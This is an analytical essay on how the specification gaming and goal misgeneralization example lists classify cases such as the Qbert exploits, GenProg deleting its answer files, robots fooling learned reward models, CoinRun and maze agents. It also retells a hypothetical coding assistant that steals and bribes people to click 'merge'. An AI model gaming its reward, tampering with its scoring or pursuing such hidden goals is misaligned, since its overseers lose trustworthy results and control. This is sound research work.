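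Lehman and colleagues file Thompson's circuit under legitimate solutions and call its success "a hoped-for result". The gaming list includes it because it exploited peculiarities of the hardware. That seems to be the kind of surprising solution Krakovna meant to exclude, unless Thompson wanted a circuit that would also work elsewhere. Even then, gaming would be a questionable label, because the circuit did distinguish the signals in training and its scores there were correct. Under new conditions it would stop working, not start pursuing some other task, so the written criteria point towards capability misgeneralization.

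The spreadsheet credits the entry to Alex Irpan, whose collection was one of those that Krakovna merged in 2018. She may have applied her test less strictly to examples from these collections than to later submissions, which could explain why the entry is on the list, but she has not published her reasons for accepting individual entries.

The robot arm with the disabled gripper is harder to judge. The researchers used MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that searches for a wide variety of good solutions instead of a single best one, to find movements that would take a small box to as many places on a table as possible. In a follow-up experiment, they disabled the gripper so that it could not open or close, and expected the arm to only push the box around clumsily. Instead, the algorithm found a way of striking the box that forced the fingers open around it, so the arm could then carry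 it to many positions.

The arm did its task better than anyone had expected, but it got around the restriction the researchers had imposed by disabling its gripper. Whether that counts as a failure depends on why they disabled it. The result spoiled the experiment if they wanted to find out what an arm can do without grasping, but it was a success if they wanted to know whether a damaged robot could still be useful. Lehman and colleagues take the less charitable view, writing that the movements undermined the experimenters' intent, and they group the case with the exploited bugs.

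Lehman and colleagues count a very similar result as a legitimate solution, and it is not in the copy of the gaming list. Another team used the MAP-Elites algorithm to search, in a single run, for a six-legged robot's fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The team assumed that no gait could keep all six feet off the ground the whole time, but the algorithm flipped the robot onto its back and had it walk on its elbows. In both experiments, the algorithm met the literal conditions in a way the researchers had thought impossible. The difference in classification depends on whether the researchers were pleased with the result, which is relevant to a definition based on intent but which a curator cannot tell from a description of the robot's behaviour.

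In another borderline entry, simulated runners with human-like muscles increased their reward by hopping, diving and making "pigeon jumps". The description doesn't mention a bug. As with the robot that slid along the ground, the label depends on whether the designers cared about the style of movement as well as the distance.

### Gaming, tampering and Qbert

Krakovna instead divides the list into reward gaming, where the designers chose the wrong reward (as for the boat), and reward tampering, where they implemented the reward wrongly or left it open to interference (as in Qbert).

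A team at the University of Freiburg trained an evolutionary algorithm to play Qbert, a game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms. Lehman and colleagues describe a run in which the agent completed the first level through a particular sequence of moves, after which the game failed to advance. The platforms blinked, and the agent gained a large number of points while wandering about. The record score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million, and the game's five-digit counter rolled over many times. Points were a poor substitute for racing in the boat example, but in Qbert they would have been a reasonable measure of play if the game had worked properly.

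The list's other Qbert entry comes from the same team's work and is harder to classify because the published accounts differ. In the spreadsheet description, the agent lures an enemy off the edge of the pyramid, earns enough points for an extra life, and repeats this forever. That account doesn't require a bug. The agent loses a life, gains a life and keeps the points, so under Krakovna's division it would be reward gaming, like the boat race. In the account by Lehman and colleagues, the agent exploits a known bug that stops the game from counting the agent's fall as a lost life, which would make it reward tampering. This account carries some weight because Patryk Chrabaszcz, a member of the Freiburg team, is a co-author.

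The division between gaming and tampering is less clear for bugs in physics simulators, because a twitching creature's speed may be measured correctly even though the physics that produced it is wrong. In DeepMind's 2020 article on specification gaming, Krakovna and colleagues treat exploits of simulator bugs as a separate class from exploits of learned reward models, but this does not settle which side of the division they fall on. If errors in the surrounding program count as errors of implementation, as the Qbert example suggests, then most of the 21 bug entries are tampering. So is the text generator, although "tampering" is a misleading word for it, because the model never touched the code that computed its reward and was simply trained on a faulty score.

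Krakovna distinguished exploiting implementation bugs from taking control of the channel that delivers the reward. When the list had 50 examples, she wrote that it contained no real case of an agent taking such control, probably because the agents of the time had too limited a range of actions. One entry comes close. GenProg, a program that repairs other programs by evolution, was scored by comparing each candidate's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted those files, and the test then gave perfect scores to it and all its peers because there was nothing left to compare against. Although the candidate did not write its own score, deleting the answers interfered with the scoring more directly than exploiting a fault in a video game does.

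Lehman and colleagues nonetheless group this case with misspecified fitness functions, alongside creatures that fall over to gain speed. They also put the superimposed carbon atoms there, although that algorithm exploited an unguarded case in a physics model, much as the aircraft-landing program in their debugging group exploited an arithmetic overflow. Their groups do not match Krakovna's division, and the saved spreadsheet has no column for either. Both schemes are useful for thinking about the examples, but neither seems to have determined what went on the list.

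### Entries that disappeared

The spreadsheet has no change log, but quotations from it show that it has changed. In November 2018 it included an entry, absent from the saved copy, about a program trained to classify skin lesions. The program had learned that lesions photographed next to a ruler were more likely to be malignant. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018) describes the entry, and Boing Boing and the blog post *How AI Agents Cheat* reproduce it.

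The entry stayed in the list for some time. Healthcare Economist's *Artificial intelligence*, a blog post from January 2021, reproduces it along with an entry about a model that predicted pneumonia from chest X-rays by identifying which machine had taken them. The post also includes an entry about a football simulation whose source dates from 2019, so the blogger cannot have taken all of the examples from the 2018 version. The X-ray entry is missing from the later copy as well.

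A third entry, quoted in Mind Matters' *AI, it turns out, can solve any problem* (2018), has also disappeared. It described a self-driving car that was rewarded for speed and learned to spin in circles. These five writers quoted or described about fifteen different entries, and three of those are gone. They chose the entries they found most striking, so this proportion is weak evidence about the whole list. Other entries may have disappeared without anyone quoting them.

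The remaining differences are small and do not affect how any example is classified. The 2018 list described a robot arm that moved a table instead of the block on it, and the later copy adds that the arm was trained with hindsight experience replay. This technique lets a system learn from a failed attempt as though it had been aiming for the result it got. The later copy also corrects a grammatical mistake in the entry on a timing attack. Ten of its entries have sources from 2019 and one has a source from 2021, so Krakovna must have added at least eleven after the original announcement.

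In an appendix to their October 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, DeepMind researchers discuss the two medical classifiers, both former entries on the specification gaming list, as possible examples of goal misgeneralization. For the skin lesion classifier, they give the intended goal as detecting tumours and the misgeneralized goal as detecting rulers. For the X-ray classifier, the intended goal is to detect pneumonia and the misgeneralized goal is to detect the hospital. They write only that one "can interpret" the cases in this way. Krakovna, who curates the gaming list, co-wrote the paper.

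This is the closest thing in the public record to an example moving between categories. Krakovna has given no public reason for removing the entries. For the medical entries, the best explanation is probably that she and her colleagues had reclassified them. But reclassification cannot explain the removal of the self-driving car entry, because a reward for speed that leads a car to spin in circles is specification gaming on any definition. That entry may have had a poor source or been too similar to other examples, and the same could be true of the medical ones.

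If the curators did adopt a new rule, they did not apply it to every similar entry. The later copy no longer includes the skin-lesion program, but it keeps the mushroom entry, in which evolved networks seemed to tell edible from poisonous items but had only learned the order in which the items appeared. SydneyF, a data scientist, had paired the two examples in a post on a software company's forum. She called both artifacts of the training data, while still presenting them as specification gaming.

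### What is known of the misgeneralization list

Much less information is available about the contents and history of the second list. Shah and colleagues did not say in their announcement how many examples it held and described only two. In one, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learns to follow an expert that knows the order. It keeps following when the researchers replace the expert with one that visits the spheres in the wrong order. In the other, the language model Gopher learns from ten worked examples to ask for the values of unknown variables before it evaluates an expression. When an expression has no unknowns, Gopher still asks a pointless question, such as "What's 6?"

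The accompanying paper gives several more examples, but this does not show that each has a row in the spreadsheet, or that the skin-lesion and X-ray classifiers moved from one spreadsheet to the other. Outside writers have not quoted the second list the way bloggers and journalists quoted the first, so there is no comparable record for reconstructing its additions and removals.

The published examples also have different origins, which affects how easy they are to check. Almost all the examples on the gaming list are accidents. Some come from papers that describe the reward exactly, but the source for the Roomba example is a tweet, and the source for the timing attack is a Hacker News comment. The misgeneralization paper presents many examples that researchers built on purpose to show that the failure can happen. They chose the scoring function, controlled what the system encountered in training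 and decided what to change afterwards, so they could establish that the feedback was correct before they called the result goal misgeneralization.

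## Shortcuts in data and flaws in learned rewards

The mushroom entry stayed on the gaming list after the skin-lesion and X-ray classifiers were removed, although all three systems seem to have relied on accidental patterns in their training data. One way to compare such cases is to ask why the shortcut scored well. The failure is specification gaming if the scores were wrong, and a candidate for goal misgeneralization if they were correct but consistent with two different rules.

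### Mushrooms and disk timing

Lehman and colleagues give the fullest account of the mushroom case. Simulated organisms, each controlled by a small neural network, met a series of objects and were rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The poisonous objects changed at random every generation, so each organism had to learn which they were during its own life. The researchers were surprised to find high-scoring networks that had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. The experiment presented food and poison strictly in turn, so a network could do well by reversing its last reward, which made it eat every other object.

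Every reward in this experiment was correct, but the rewards fit both "learn which objects are safe" and "eat every other object". Evolution found the second rule, which was easier. This suggests misgeneralization, though Lehman and colleagues list the case under misspecified fitness functions and Krakovna lists it as gaming.

There is an argument for classifying the example as gaming, because the shortcut of eating every other item may have scored better than learning which items were food. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) describe the published experiment in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, the paper that the gaming list cites. An organism is offered four items a day, two nutritious and two poisonous. After five days the season changes and four different items appear. A life lasts six alternating seasons, so the organism is offered 120 items. An organism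 with a perfect memory that tasted every unfamiliar item once would eat poison four times. If food and poison had alternated throughout, an organism that ate every other item could have made only one mistake. That would fit Shah and colleagues' description of gaming, in which the optimal behaviour for the scoring function is undesirable.

In the published experiment, Ellefsen and colleagues presented each day's items in random order and did not report the exploit, so it probably happened in an earlier version. Lehman and colleagues say that randomizing the order solved the problem, and their anecdote is first-hand because Jeff Clune is an author of both papers. The description in *Specification Gaming Examples* is less reliable. It says the networks classified mushrooms without learning any features of the "input images", but the published set-up had no images, and each item switched on its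 own input neuron.

The mushroom networks fit goal misgeneralization poorly too. The researchers found the shortcut by examining the networks, and Lehman and colleagues mention no test in which the already evolved networks were given items in a new order. In such a test, a network that ate every other item would have been right about half the time. It also could not have done the intended task without much more evolution, because it barely responded to the item in front of it. The formal definition of misgeneralization requires that ability, so a strict reader would call the result a capability failure.

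Much less is known about the timing attack, because the entry's only source is a Hacker News comment. According to the gaming list, a genetic algorithm for classifying images evolved a way to infer their labels from the images' locations on a hard drive. Presumably the images of each class were stored close together and took a characteristic time to load. If so, the labels were correct, and a program could predict them from either the picture or the loading time, but it is hard to check what the program could measure. The timing attack looks more like a hack than the mushroom case does, because the program used information that its designer never meant to provide. But neither written definition requires a system's information to come from an approved source.

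### Rulers, hospitals, smiles and snow

In the appendix to their misgeneralization paper, Shah and colleagues suggest that spurious correlations in image classification (accidental links between a label and an irrelevant feature) "can be viewed as goal misgeneralization". They give four main cases. The last column of the table shows how much evidence there is for each shortcut, according to their summaries of the original studies.

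| Classifier | Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal | Evidence for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Detect tumours | Detect rulers | The classifier was more likely to call an image malignant if it showed a ruler |
| Chest X-rays | Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital | The classifier was more likely to predict pneumonia at hospitals with sicker patients |
| Faces | Detect criminals | Detect smiles | Critics suggested that the non-criminals were smiling and the criminals frowning |
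| Wolves and huskies | Detect wolves | Detect snow | The classifier answered "wolf" if there was snow and "husky" if there was not |

Only the wolf classifier clearly had the goal in the third column. Under Shah and colleagues' practical requirements, the system should be near-optimal at some other task. A skin classifier that is "more likely" to call a lesion malignant when a ruler is in the image may still base most of its answer on the lesion. Similarly, a system that gives some weight to the hospital does not necessarily have the goal of detecting the hospital.

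It is also unclear whether the medical shortcuts did any harm. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern discusses press reports of the ruler problem in another skin cancer paper, whose classifier did well on independent test sets. Dermatologists tend to measure only the lesions that worry them, so a ruler is a real sign of danger. Gwern doubts that the shortcut would hurt performance in practice unless dermatologists stopped measuring. Likewise, if the hospital's patients really are sicker, knowing where an X-ray came from improves the prediction for as long as that remains true. Misgeneralization requires bad behaviour in a new situation, and a ruler in a training photograph is not evidence of that.

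A related skin cancer study by Winkler and colleagues came closer to isolating such an effect. It compared photographs of the same lesions before and after doctors highlighted them with purple ink, and found that the ink made a commercial classifier more likely to call them malignant. Gwern objects that the training data already included purple markings, and that the classifier may have been using them sensibly as a sign of a doctor's concern. The comparison doesn't show that the ink made the classifier less accurate in ordinary use.

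The face classifier has the weakest support. Wu and Zhang tried to predict criminality from photographs, in research that Shah and colleagues explicitly decline to endorse. The misgeneralized goal of detecting smiles comes from a critique of the dataset, not from a test of what the classifier used. Gwern found another difference between the two groups of photographs in Wu and Zhang's reply to their critics. The criminals' pictures were government identity photographs, while most of the others came from the websites of organizations such as law firms and estate agents. The classifier could have used almost any feature that distinguishes these two kinds of photograph.

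The labels for the faces are also doubtful. According to Gwern, the criminals' photographs came from government notices about wanted suspects, some of whom may have committed no crime. If so, some of the training feedback was incorrect, which makes the case more like specification gaming. And if a face reveals nothing about criminality, no retraining could make the classifier capable of the intended task, so the formal definition of goal misgeneralization would exclude the case anyway.

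The wolf classifier's labels, by contrast, were correct, but they fitted "wolf" and "snow" equally well because Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately chosen only pictures of wolves with snow. They wanted a bad classifier so that they could test whether people would notice the problem when shown explanations of its decisions. Almost everyone did, and their trust in the classifier fell substantially. Gwern points out that a 2017 blog post retold the story as though the network had learned the wrong thing by accident. Shah and colleagues do say that the choice of pictures was intentional. Even so, on a strict reading of the definition, nothing went wrong, because the designers wanted a snow detector and got one.

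People have long embellished stories of this kind as they retell them. Gwern's essay is mainly about a neural network that supposedly learned to recognize tanks by the weather in the photographs. After collecting many incompatible versions, Gwern concluded that this probably never happened and that the story may have come from a question Edward Fredkin asked at a talk in the 1960s. Neither the saved gaming list nor Shah and colleagues' appendix includes the story.

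Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a better documented accident. Dietterich's students photographed 54 classes of insects in alcohol, one class at a time. Different bubbles formed on different days, and the classifier learned to recognize the bubbles instead of the insects. Dietterich's lesson was to always randomize, which also fixed the mushroom experiment.

### Whether the sorting is consistent

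Apart from the faces, whose labels are questionable, the shortcuts scored well because the scores, though correct as far as anyone can tell, fitted both the intended rule and the shortcut. The mushroom networks and the timing attack therefore seem to belong with the rulers and the snow. This objection comes from comparing the cases with the written definitions, not from a complaint by the people who made the lists. SydneyF did group the mushrooms with the rulers in print, but she called both specification gaming.

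The training method predicts which list an example is on better than the written criteria do. The mushroom networks and the timing attack came from evolutionary algorithms, whereas the four cases in Shah and colleagues' appendix are image classifiers trained on labelled pictures. When Krakovna announced the gaming list, she named evolutionary algorithms that game their fitness function as a typical case, so a submission about evolution may have seemed to belong there. Sorting by training method can't have been a firm rule, since the gaming list once included the skin-lesion and X-ray classifiers. It would also be hard to defend, because Shah and colleagues intend their definition to cover any learning process.

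Gwern, whom the gaming list credits for the timing attack entry, may also have influenced its placement. Gwern's essay separates dataset bias from wrong reward functions, and classes the ruler, X-ray and criminality examples as dataset bias and the timing attack as a wrong reward function. One reason to separate them is that no amount of additional or more representative data can fix a wrong reward. But shuffling the images on the disk would presumably have stopped the timing attack, just as shuffling the food stopped the mushroom exploit, so by Gwern's own test the timing attack looks like dataset bias.

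### Whether the dataset belongs to the specification

All of these cases could count as gaming under a broader idea of specification. DeepMind (2020) counted the training environment as part of the task specification, and an image classifier's dataset plays much the same role. By that standard, someone who trains a classifier only on wolves photographed in snow has specified the task badly, even if every label is right. The ruler, hospital and smile cases would move to the gaming list for the same reason.

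That change would also reclassify the clearest examples of misgeneralization as gaming. The agent that ran past the coin trained only on levels with the coin at the end, and Alice's flight assistant never saw her choose between two non-stop flights. Misgeneralization would keep only examples like the shield-collecting agent, whose training did contain the information needed to tell the goals apart. Those examples are more doubtful because they look most like ordinary incomplete learning.

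If every feature that a dataset fails to vary counts as a mistake in the specification, it would also be very hard to specify any task correctly. Shah and colleagues point out that many features of the world hardly vary during training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major war. No dataset can vary all of them, so nearly every failure to generalize would count as a specification failure.

When DeepMind (2022) introduced goal misgeneralization, it said that the problem can occur "even when the AI system is trained with a correct specification". For the coin and snow examples, that only makes sense if "specification" no longer includes the training environment. The mathematics in Shah and colleagues' paper supports this narrower meaning. They write the score as *s*(*f*, *D*), where *f* is the model and *D* is the training dataset. The scoring function takes the dataset as an input, so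 the function can be right even when the data is too limited.

On this reading, Ellefsen and colleagues scored the mushroom experiment sensibly, since food eaten minus poison eaten is a good measure whatever order the items come in. The fault was in *D*, where food and poison alternated. Eating every other item was the best strategy only for that sequence, so the argument that the optimal behaviour was undesirable no longer shows that the mushroom case is gaming.

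All the shortcut cases therefore count as gaming under the broad meaning, while the narrow one excludes the mushrooms and the timing attack, so neither matches the published classification. The narrow meaning is more useful because it distinguishes collecting better data from writing a better score, but adopting it means accepting that at least two entries on the gaming list are doubtful.

### When the reward is itself learned

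In some systems, the score comes from another model, which can also generalize badly. Six entries on the gaming list involve a learned reward model, which is trained on human judgements or examples and supplies the reward for training another system.

In the clearest of the six, a robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Its developers trained a classifier to distinguish images of the finished task from other images, and used the classifier's estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot found a peculiar way of moving its arm that made the classifier output a probability of 1.0, although the object was not on the marker. The list quotes the developers' explanation that the classifier had never trained on this kind of negative example.

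Their explanation supports two classifications of the same event, depending on which model one looks at.

| | The reward model | The robot |
|---|---|---|
| What it learned from | Images labelled as success or failure | The reward model's estimates |
| Was the feedback correct? | Yes, but it left out unusual arm movements | No, an unsolved task received the highest possible reward |
| What went wrong | It misjudged an unfamiliar image | It learned to produce that image |
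| Type of failure | Misgeneralization | Specification gaming |

The developers were explaining the failure, not disputing its place on the list. Applying the definitions to each model separately gives the failure two classifications. Krakovna and her DeepMind colleagues deliberately count exploits of learned reward models as specification gaming, so their list classifies the failure by applying the definitions to the robot.

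The reward model's failure is less clearly a case of *goal* misgeneralization. A classifier fooled by a strange arm movement may not be doing any other task competently, in which case it has simply broken down. Some of the Atari entries, in which agents learned from reward models based on human preferences, fit better. In *Hero*, the reward model rewarded shots that seemed about to hit a spider but barely missed. In *Private Eye*, it rewarded actions that seemed to lead to capturing a suspect but didn't. These models might have been competently detecting something close to success. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a similar fault led the model to reward the agent too early for an action that only seemed to lead to grabbing the key.

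All this assumes that the human feedback was correct. One can check this with a counterfactual test, by asking what feedback the trainers would have given to behaviour that did not occur in training. If they would have marked a near miss in *Hero* as a failure, the reward model misgeneralized, but if they would also have mistaken it for a hit, the model had learned their judgement faithfully and the error was theirs. The list does not record what feedback they would have given. The entry for *Pong* is even less informative, since it records only that bouncing the ball back and forth fooled the reward predictor, and not whether the human judges also liked long rallies.

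The robot hand that seemed to grasp an object is an example of the second possibility. It moved between the object and the camera, which, according to the list, tricked the human evaluator. Gwern describes the evaluator as a neural network trained to predict human evaluations. Both descriptions can be true, since a person looking at the same camera image would have made the same mistake. The reward model had no correct judgement to generalize from, so the case is specification gaming from either point of view.

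### Where one system ends and another begins

Shah and colleagues classify their flight-booking example as goal misgeneralization, even though it has nearly the same structure as the Atari cases. In the example, the assistant infers weights from Alice's past choices. These weights are a learned reward that generalizes badly, and the booking step maximizes it.

The difference is where they draw the system's boundary. They treat the learned reward as part of the assistant and agreement with Alice's choices as the scoring function, which was correct. If the booking step counts as a separate system, it maximized a flawed objective and the failure is specification gaming. The Atari cases can be reclassified in the same way. If the reward model and the agent count as one system, its feedback came from people, and if those people judged correctly, the whole system misgeneralized.

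The written definitions have no condition about how hard a system searches. "Gaming" may still be a more natural word for what the Atari agent did, because it had many opportunities to search for weaknesses in its reward model, whereas the flight assistant only chose from a short list. This comparison, too, comes from applying the definitions to both examples.

A system trained with a learned reward model can also misbehave for reasons other than a flaw in that model. Shah and colleagues imagine a future programming assistant whose reward model learns from programmers' comparisons of proposed code changes. The assistant learns the goal of getting people to click the "merge" button. During training, the best way to do this is to write good code, but later the assistant steals money and bribes people to click. Nothing in the story suggests that the reward model would have approved of the bribes.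 The reward model gave sensible scores, but the assistant misgeneralized from them.

Two other entries on the gaming list involve learned models of the environment. In one, an agent practised inside a learned imitation of a video game and discovered movements that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming. The other concerns planners that choose actions by predicting their results. Gwern quotes Mishra and colleagues, who explain that such a planner may pick actions very different from those in the model's training data, where its predictions are no longer valid. In their tests, some models predicted that an object would move without being touched, or that a robot arm would pass through it. Such a plan scores highly in the model but poorly in reality. Langosco and colleagues' quick test classifies a high score as gaming and a low score as misgeneralization, so the two scores give opposite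 answers.

The same fix sometimes works whichever category an example is put in. For the robot with the goal classifier, the developers could label images of the odd arm movement as failures and retrain the classifier. This would make the training data more varied and also correct the robot's reward. For the hand in front of the camera, more labels from the same angle would repeat the mistake, so the evaluators would need a second view.

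## What controlled experiments show about the misgeneralization examples

Nobody seems to have tested the mushroom networks on items in a new order. Most of the standard misgeneralization examples, however, come from experiments designed around that kind of test. Researchers trained a system where two goals earned about the same reward, then changed the situation to see which goal it followed. The feedback in these experiments is rarely in doubt, but it remains open whether the system was pursuing some other goal and whether it could have pursued the intended one.

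### The moved coin

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is worth 10 points and ends the episode. Nothing else affects the score. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 randomly generated levels, with the coin always against the wall at the right end, and then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level, still avoiding the hazards.

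An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident, so its success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Their agent touched the real coin more often than that, so it may have been somewhat attracted to it. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment at DeepMind with a different learning algorithm and ten random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run). Their agent earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible.

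In *CoinRun*, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI and his co-authors used a cruder baseline, a program that picks at random among three rightward moves. The program got the coin in 55.50% of levels, against 59.13% for a normally trained agent. They think the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. The invisible coin is the better control because it changes only whether the agent can see the coin.

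Small changes to CoinRun's training levels removed most of the failure. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often. In DeepMind's version, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. Only the levels differed between these runs, and the reward stayed the same. If the reward had caused the failure, moving a few coins would not have corrected it, so these results are the best evidence that CoinRun does not belong on the specification gaming list.

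It is harder to say which wrong goal the agent learned. Its network had two parts, an "actor" that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated how much reward would follow. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going, away from where the critic's estimates were highest. "Move right" therefore describes the actor better than the usual summary, "go to the end of the level". The researchers argue that they only need to show that some plausible wrong goal exists.

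Outside experts have accepted the label. Jacob Hilton, who had earlier studied the internal workings of a CoinRun agent, commented under the 2021 post by jbkjr and Langosco that the agent was undoubtedly best described as heading for the end of the level. He also pointed out that the network they used to analyze that agent's internal features had been trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test was further from its training than they had realized. Another commenter, adamShimi, noticed that agents died or got stuck more often as the share of randomized levels rose, and wondered whether they had learned that the task was more complicated without becoming competent enough to do it, but nobody in the thread answered.

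### Cheese in the corner

In Langosco and colleagues' first maze experiment, a mouse agent earned reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner. These agents did better as the region grew, but they still relied on location until the region was quite large, even though many of their training mazes had the cheese outside the corner itself.

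In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues rebuilt the maze to test how much contrary evidence an agent can ignore. They varied the share of training levels in which going to the corner was wrong. With ordinary training, the failure persisted until that share reached about 10%. In a variant where the rival goal was to reach a dish that usually held the cheese, about 1% was enough to prevent it. Langosco and colleagues' 2% for CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold, and they had not tested a smaller share.

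One of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorems explains why a few contrary levels may not be enough. Suppose each level pays between 0 and 1, and a share *α* of training levels separates the two goals. An agent that follows the wrong goal everywhere still does perfectly on the other levels and loses at most 1 on each separating level, so

average reward ≥ best possible average − *α*

If *α* is 1%, the wrong goal lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.01. Real training stops short of the best possible score, and if it stops within 0.01 of it, the wrong goal may remain. The theorem shows that whether such a failure should count as ordinary incomplete learning depends on how precisely the training optimizes as well as on what the feedback contained, but it doesn't settle which failures should count.

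Experiments on one of these agents complicate the misgeneralization label. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues tested a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in a five-by-five region at the top right. They used about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the top-right corner diverged. The network reached the cheese in about 71% of them. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was close, and three measures of distance predicted its choice 82.4% of the time.

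Mini and colleagues keep the term goal misgeneralization but conclude that the network has several goals and that the situation determines which one it follows. This fits DeepMind's definition, in which a goal is always relative to a setting, so the network can be said to misgeneralize in mazes where the cheese is far away. But someone could define the setting after seeing the results, and so find a misgeneralized goal in any agent that sometimes fails. No critic seems to have raised this objection to the published examples.

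### Yellow lines and yellow gems

In Langosco and colleagues' other maze experiment, the agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. In the 2021 version, an agent trained to reach a yellow gem preferred a yellow star to a red gem. Both results suggest that the agents had learned to pursue yellow objects.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original set-up shrank the agent's image of the maze, which made line objects disappear about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the agent's apparent preference for the gem could have come from not seeing the line. They redrew the objects, used small mazes without dead ends and trained over 1,000 agents. The first agent still preferred the gem to the red line, so poor visibility does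 not explain the whole effect.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. Most strongly preferred the gem to a red line, but several had no preference. When the choice was between the gem and a green line, many agents preferred the line and others the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this to how the network receives color. It gets each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red and green together, so an agent can find a yellow line through either the red or the green channel. An agent that happened to use the green channel will also detect a green line and may go to it, which looks like a preference for shape although shape has little to do with it.

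The explanation is incomplete. Agents' choices between a red and a green line accounted for only about 56% of the variation in how strongly they preferred the gem to a red line, and a few agents did not fit the pattern at all. But the explanation still undermines the description of the goal as "reach yellow objects", because many agents seem to have been following something that has no ordinary name.

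More recent work points towards shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 maze agents, some on one goal object and others on two in succession. They then gave each agent every possible choice between two of 24 objects, which makes 276 pairs. To find out whether the choices were coherent, they gave each object a single score *s* for each agent and assumed that

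P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

This formula could not describe an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. With scores estimated from three quarters of the data, it correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training had rewarded consistency between unfamiliar objects, so the result supports describing the agents as having goals. In these mazes, agents tended to follow shape more than colour. They also kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked.

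The finding that agents generalize by colour therefore applied only to one set-up. None of these researchers disputes that the original agent misgeneralized, if its designers wanted it to seek lines. Their results cast doubt on which goal it pursued instead, and DeepMind's definition also requires someone to specify that goal.

### Keys, chests and a rival reading

In Keys and Chests, each key opens one chest, and the agent earns reward only for opening chests. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the tests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. They describe its goal as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests".

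Commenting on the 2021 post, adamShimi suggested that the goal might instead be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests, and asked whether the agent did go on to open the rest. On this reading, the agent achieves the outcome its designers wanted, only later than necessary. That looks more like an inefficient method than a wrong goal, and is hard to call inconsistent with the intended task. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that surplus keys bring the agent no benefit, but the only drawback they mention is the delay, which lowers the value of later rewards.

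They also report that the agent earned much less in the test mazes than in training, but this alone does not settle the question, since the two kinds of maze may not have offered the same number of chests that could be opened. Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed this difficulty by training agents mostly on levels with three keys and ten chests and testing them on levels with ten keys and three chests, so an agent could open at most three chests in either. Agents still did badly in the test levels unless around 10% of their training levels had also had ten keys and three chests. This favours the original reading, at least for their agents, because an agent that reliably opened every chest after a detour should have lost less.

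Sometimes the original agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. By the written criteria, those episodes look like capability failures because this behavior is ineffective for both collecting keys and opening chests, though no critic has made the point.

### Shields, trees and pointless questions

DeepMind's own examples involve more than moving an object. In Monster Gridworld, Shah and colleagues placed an agent on a 14-by-14 grid with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect shields while monsters remain, then collect apples.

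Shah and colleagues trained the agent in 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present, and tested it in 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, trained agents often destroyed all the monsters, but the agent trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

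The failure was partial, since Shah and colleagues place the agent's goal in the middle of a spectrum between always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters are present. Their practical requirements include a near-optimal score on some non-trivial task, but they compare the agent only with a random agent and with agents trained on longer episodes. They do not report the best possible score for "collect apples and shields", the goal they attribute to the agent. The example probably shows what they say it does, but the evidence is incomplete by their own criteria. No critic has raised this objection, which comes from applying those criteria to the example.

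Tree Gridworld has no separate test phase. An agent earns 1 for each tree it chops on a grid that starts with ten, and it never stops learning. With *n* trees left, the chance that a new one appears is

*r* = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11))

This is about 22% with five trees standing, about 9% with one, and one in a million with none. To get as many trees as possible in the long run, an agent should leave some standing.

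At first the agent chopped so poorly that any improvement brought more reward. It then became good enough to clear most of its grids, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to stop chopping when six or fewer trees remained. Shah and colleagues place the misgeneralization at the point where reward peaked before collapsing, when all the agent's experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". In other runs, where a cleared forest could never regrow, the agent never recovered.

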